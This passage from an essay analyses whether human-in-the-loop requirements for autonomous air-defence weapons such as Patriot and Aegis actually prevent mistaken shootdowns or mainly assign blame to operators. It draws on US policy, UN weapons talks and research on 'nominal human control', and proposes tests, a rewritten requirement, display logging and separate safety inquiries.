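The directive is more specific about displays, which must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system takes by itself. They must also show the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console like that might have saved Lieutenant White in 2003, because the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready apparently didn't realise that the system would then fire.

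The armed services must also train crews, test weapons under realistic conditions and retest them after changes. One senior official oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". These should give the machine a standard to meet, but the directive mentions no standard for the crew, such as how many of the machine's mistakes an average operator has to catch.

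Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt, and this exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis. It has some justification, since armed forces have used such systems for decades and the rules on displays and testing still apply. But it means the weapons that give operators the least time to react don't need approval from those officials.

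The directive's central standard is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving key terms ambiguous. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is a good reason not to set the same number of seconds for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't set a separate number for each.

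The phrase can also reassure people more than it should. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong".

### Britain and the UN talks

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain's delegate explained the policy at a UN expert meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), she said that human mechanisms of control are "only one facet" of what keeps a weapon lawful, and warned against concentrating on responsibility at a single point in the weapon's life.

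The Patriot accidents support her argument, since limits on where the system could fire automatically would have done more good than a veto in the last few seconds. But spreading control over a weapon's whole life can leave no particular person responsible for getting it right.

The meeting was part of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September the experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement, including a requirement of "control and human judgment". Their chairman called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations because a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been dropped, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

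The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how Russia resisted the word "negotiate" until about 3:30 in the morning. By then the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared too.

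The talks have not produced a binding handback requirement, but the arguments over wording showed what governments think an operator can do. Under one proposal, people should keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that a human was unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel disliked the phrase "human judgment and control" because it might suggest continuous supervision. Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it did not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript.

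These objections have some merit. Armed forces couldn't obey a rule that demanded a working veto over every interception, and they would probably put someone at a console and claim they had complied. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a more useful position. It told the meeting that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which doesn't always mean controlling the weapon directly. They can do this by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration in advance, but the committee insisted that such limits must be mandatory.

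In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Good faith mostly means honesty. An operator who has eight seconds to decide and approves a shot at a convincing false track has acted in good faith, even though the shot destroys a friendly aircraft. The American wording might usefully protect that operator from blame, but it wouldn't make the shot any less likely.

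Some of the practical measures in the drafts have a similar problem. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed a provision for the ability to deactivate an autonomous weapon, but Patriot crews could already halt an engagement in 2003. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, also included provisions for realistic simulations and proper operator training, which would at least show whether anyone could deactivate the weapon in time.

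### The case for safety

People can draw on knowledge that isn't in a machine's data. The captain of USS Sides relied partly on such knowledge when he decided that Flight 655 was no threat. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a missile warning centre, saw an alert for five American missiles and judged it a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five.

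A person can also wait, as officers at two Patriot batteries in Iraq did when they doubted that the missiles on their screens were real. People who expect to explain their decisions may check the machine more carefully, as Skitka and her colleagues found in their flight simulation.

Operators have probably prevented many more mistaken attacks than anyone has recorded. Shootdowns lead to inquiries, but nobody investigates when an operator hesitates and the aircraft lands safely, so the public record makes operators look worse than they are. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would help correct this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

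The known cases where a person judged correctly don't show that a last-second handback works, though. The captain of Sides had an easier decision than the captain of Vincennes. Petrov's job was to report an attack, so a wrong decision would not by itself have fired a weapon. The Patriot battery that spared the second F/A-18 had more time to assess it than the battery that shot White down had. Human judgment can also make things worse, as it did on Vincennes.

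### The case for legal cover

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argued that decades of added automation had left operators with a small but very demanding job, deciding within moments whether to trust a system they can't fully follow. They think armed forces have gradually come to accept this as normal, so a weapon can count as under human control even when its operator hardly controls it.

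Bode (2026), in *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, calls this "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform important legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, similarly argue that human oversight of AI targeting in recent wars satisfies the rule on paper while incentives and automation bias undermine it.

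Ben Green found the same pattern outside warfare. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies require of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. The policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm it does. Military crews train more than most officials who use such software, so his conclusion may not fully apply to them, but they also tend to have far less time.

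None of this proves that anyone wants an operator to blame. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, who proposed war torts, and her co-authors Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain why a requirement can fail without bad motives. Lawmakers notice something that machines do badly and people do well, and add a person without asking whether the combination will work. The paper also lists nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including correcting errors, keeping the system going when it fails, slowing it down, treating the people affected with dignity, and giving the law someone to hold liable.

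Someone who approves a strike an hour beforehand can answer for it afterwards but can't correct a late error. A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" doesn't specify whether that person must be able to correct errors or only answer for the strike, so a military can satisfy it with a person who does nothing except accept liability.

Some governments openly want a human involved for legal reasons. Panama's delegate told the September meeting that human control was necessary partly to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. That motive isn't cynical, since victims are better off when someone is held responsible. But the requirement becomes legal cover when the person held responsible had no real control and blaming them ends the search for anyone who did.

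In the United States, the law already shields many of the officials and contractors who might want legal cover, so shifting liability to an operator gives them little extra protection. The benefit is more likely to be political, because a programme survives more easily if an accident looks like one crew's mistake. A political benefit would be closer to what Elish described, and harder to find in legal documents.

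### Judging a requirement by its effect

Drafters rarely record their motives, and the same requirement could come from a worried engineer or from a lawyer looking for someone to blame. It makes more sense to ask about the requirement's effect, namely whether the weapon would make fewer serious mistakes with an operator than without one.

Suppose a weapon labels 1,000 tracks as missiles during a war. Of these, 990 are missiles and ten are friendly aircraft. The table compares three ways of using the weapon.

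| | No operator | Operator with 8 seconds | Operator with 40 seconds and a second source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Real missiles not engaged | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Shootdowns that an operator approved | 0 | 9 | 3 |

With eight seconds, the operators save one aircraft and let five missiles through, so the requirement probably causes more deaths than it prevents. But nine shootdowns now have an operator's approval on record, whereas none did before. With more time and information, the operators save seven aircraft and let three missiles through, which may well be worth it. Both arrangements could satisfy the same written requirement.

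### Five tests

No armed force publishes figures like these, so outsiders need questions that they can ask about a requirement before there has been an accident.

The operator needs enough time to understand the situation as well as to press a button. That time should be counted from when the operator could first know of the problem. Otherwise, designers could meet any minimum by counting from the radar's first detection.

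The operator needs enough information to check the system, including some evidence that didn't come from that system. They also need to know what isn't working, and the new watch on Gettysburg didn't know that.

The operator must have real authority to hold fire, without asking permission or being punished if a reasonable decision to wait turns out badly. An operator ordered to trust the system has a formal veto but can't use it in practice. Neither can one who is also handling radio reports about two battles, as the air-defence adviser on Vincennes was.

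**A safe default.** If nobody answers in time, the system should do whatever is least dangerous in that place.

Weapons should be tested with crews who have ordinary training and fatigue and don't know when a failure is coming. If the crew misses the failure, the weapon should fail the test. Otherwise the tester can blame each miss on operator error and pass the weapon, which would repeat the problem Elish saw in the certification of autopilots. Green wants a similar rule for government software, requiring agencies to show that human oversight will work before they rely on it.

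Trials have limits because serious errors may be very rare. If crews complete 300 trials without a mistake, the tester can be about 95% confident that they make mistakes less than 1% of the time. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. To show at the same confidence level that a system does better than that, a tester would need about 60,000 flawless trials. Testers therefore have to insert errors and count how many the crews catch. This measures the crew's value as a safeguard, but not how often the machine will go wrong in war.

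The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### A weak requirement, rewritten

Here is an invented requirement of the kind that might appear in a specification:

> If the system's confidence in a target falls below 90%, it shall alert the operator, who shall confirm or cancel the engagement. If the operator does not respond, the system shall proceed. The operator remains responsible for all engagements.

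This requirement allows the alert to come with only two seconds left, although it sounds careful because the system reports its doubt and a person makes the decision. The operator gets no explanation of the doubt and no other evidence. They may cancel, but nothing protects them if the target turns out to be a real missile, and the system fires if they haven't decided in time. Nobody has to test whether crews can make the decision under these conditions. The operator also gets no alert if the system is 97% confident in a false track.

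The last sentence of the requirement does nothing to prevent an accident. It only settles who will answer for one. A better version would be longer:

1. The system shall ask for a decision early enough to leave the operator the time that ordinary crews needed in trials to judge such tracks correctly, for example 30 seconds.
2. With the request, it shall show why it is unsure, the target's speed, height and course, at least one source of evidence that did not produce the label, and any known fault in the equipment.
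3. The operator may hold fire or switch off automatic mode without permission. Nobody shall punish an operator for a reasonable decision to wait.
4. If the operator doesn't answer, or there is too little time to ask, the system shall hold fire, unless a commander has authorised automatic fire in advance for a stated area, period and type of target. The record shall then name the commander who authorised it.
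5. Before the weapon enters service, and after each major change, ordinary crews shall face errors inserted without warning, including false tracks in which the system is highly confident. Every error that gets through counts as a failure of the system.

In the earlier worked example, the slower missile left the operator 38 seconds, enough time to be asked for a decision. The faster one left only 9 seconds, which was too short, so a commander would have made that decision beforehand.

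Designers might get round the first item by making the system report uncertainty less often, which would leave fewer handbacks that could be late. The last item is meant to catch this, because crews would then face false tracks that the system rated as certain, with no warning, and would probably miss many of them. The new version still doesn't solve silent failures. Where crews keep missing these failures, the commander shouldn't authorise automatic fire.

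Meeting the rewritten requirement would also take equipment and crew time. A second source of evidence may require another radar or a working datalink, which a unit at the front may not have. Trials with ordinary crews would take them away from other duties.

### When holding fire also kills

If an air-defense battery holds fire, a missile may hit a barracks. The directive's options of stopping or requesting human input therefore suit a weapon searching for targets better than one defending people.

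A simple calculation shows why no single default can be right everywhere. Suppose a missile would kill 50 people and the interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping it, so that firing at a real missile saves 25 lives on average. If the track is really an aircraft, firing kills everyone on board. Firing saves more lives than it costs if the probability that the track is a missile is higher than:

people on board ÷ (people on board + 25)

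For a fighter with a crew of two, that is 2 ÷ 27, or about 7%. For an airliner carrying 290 people, it is 290 ÷ 315, or about 92%. A commander who knows that no airliners are flying might sensibly let the system fire on weak evidence, but the same setting would be reckless near a civilian airport. The calculation also leaves out a lot, including that the law of war requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target, and that a crew that shoots down its own side's aircraft may stop trusting its weapon, as happened in Iraq.

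The probability and the number of people at risk vary by place and day, and the operator can't work them out in eight seconds. A commander can estimate them roughly beforehand, with help from people who know the flight schedules and how often the system shows false tracks. So when nobody has time to judge each shot, the honest course is for the commander to choose the default and answer for it. The authorisation should also expire, because the threat changes.

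This could make the commander the next moral crumple zone if nobody has told them about the system's faults. The record therefore also needs to include the unit that reports a false track and the office that fails to pass the report on.

Commanders can sometimes avoid the dilemma by keeping friendly aircraft away from the battery, moving people into shelters or limiting automatic fire to targets on flight paths that no aircraft could follow. Each option also has drawbacks. Longer routes use more fuel, and a strict limit on flight paths might prevent automatic fire at cruise missiles, which fly much like aircraft.

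### What the operator saw

Even a good handback requirement will sometimes fail, and the inquiry that follows affects both who gets the blame and whether the fault gets fixed. An inquiry can't judge an operator fairly without knowing what was on the screen. The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", which are useful but don't show what the operator saw. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on the data tapes but not on the captain's large displays, so a log of the machine's data alone would make a crew like that look more careless than it was.

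The log should therefore reproduce each operator's display, along with alerts, mode changes and key presses, so that investigators can replay it at the original speed. They could also show the replay to other crews without revealing the outcome. If most of those crews would also have fired, the decision to fire is much harder to call negligent.

Such logs have drawbacks. An enemy who captured one would learn how the weapon identifies targets, and the recorders would have to survive combat. Operators may also see the logs as surveillance, with some reason, since they will help convict some operators as well as clear others. The logs also can't show whether anyone was looking at the right part of the screen.

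### Inquiries that reach the programme office

Ding criticized the Vincennes report for overlooking the people who designed the system. To correct this, a government could instruct each inquiry to find out who approved the display, what testers warned about and who decided to put the weapon into service anyway. The inquiry would need at least one member from outside the service that bought the weapon.

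Better records before an accident would make this easier. Bode recommends documenting concerns and risks so that they pass along the chain of command, and giving operators a way to report problems to the people responsible for earlier stages. She also wants operators to be able to check a system's output against other sources. If the crews on Gettysburg had been able to report their IFF faults this way, the ship's next watch might have known about them, and investigators could have seen who received the warnings and did nothing.

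Wider inquiries take longer, and crews may have to keep using the weapon in the meantime. Much of the evidence will be secret or belong to the manufacturer. Some of the officials will have retired, and they may fairly object that investigators are judging a choice from the 1970s by what everyone learned later. Hindsight bias can be as unfair to an engineer as to an operator. An inquiry that finds forty causes may also lead to no action on any of them, so it should have to name the office responsible for each repair and set a date.

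### Separating safety from discipline

An operator who expects a reprimand has good reason to say as little as possible. Civil aviation therefore investigates accidents to prevent future ones and leaves blame to other proceedings. American forces also run separate safety investigations for many accidents and can promise witnesses confidentiality. If every mistaken engagement were investigated this way, an operator could admit to misreading the screen or ignoring an alert without supplying evidence for their own punishment. The proposed repository of near misses needs similar protection, because few crews will report that they almost shot down a friendly aircraft if the report can end their careers.

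Discipline would remain possible, but a different team would have to gather its own evidence in a second inquiry, and witnesses would go over the same events twice. Some people who deserve punishment may escape it because the best evidence against them is confidential, so most such schemes exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

The families of the dead are harmed most, since they may learn that investigators know exactly what happened and won't tell them. The safety team could publish its findings without names, but if only one officer was in charge of the battery that night, leaving out the name would do little to hide who it was.
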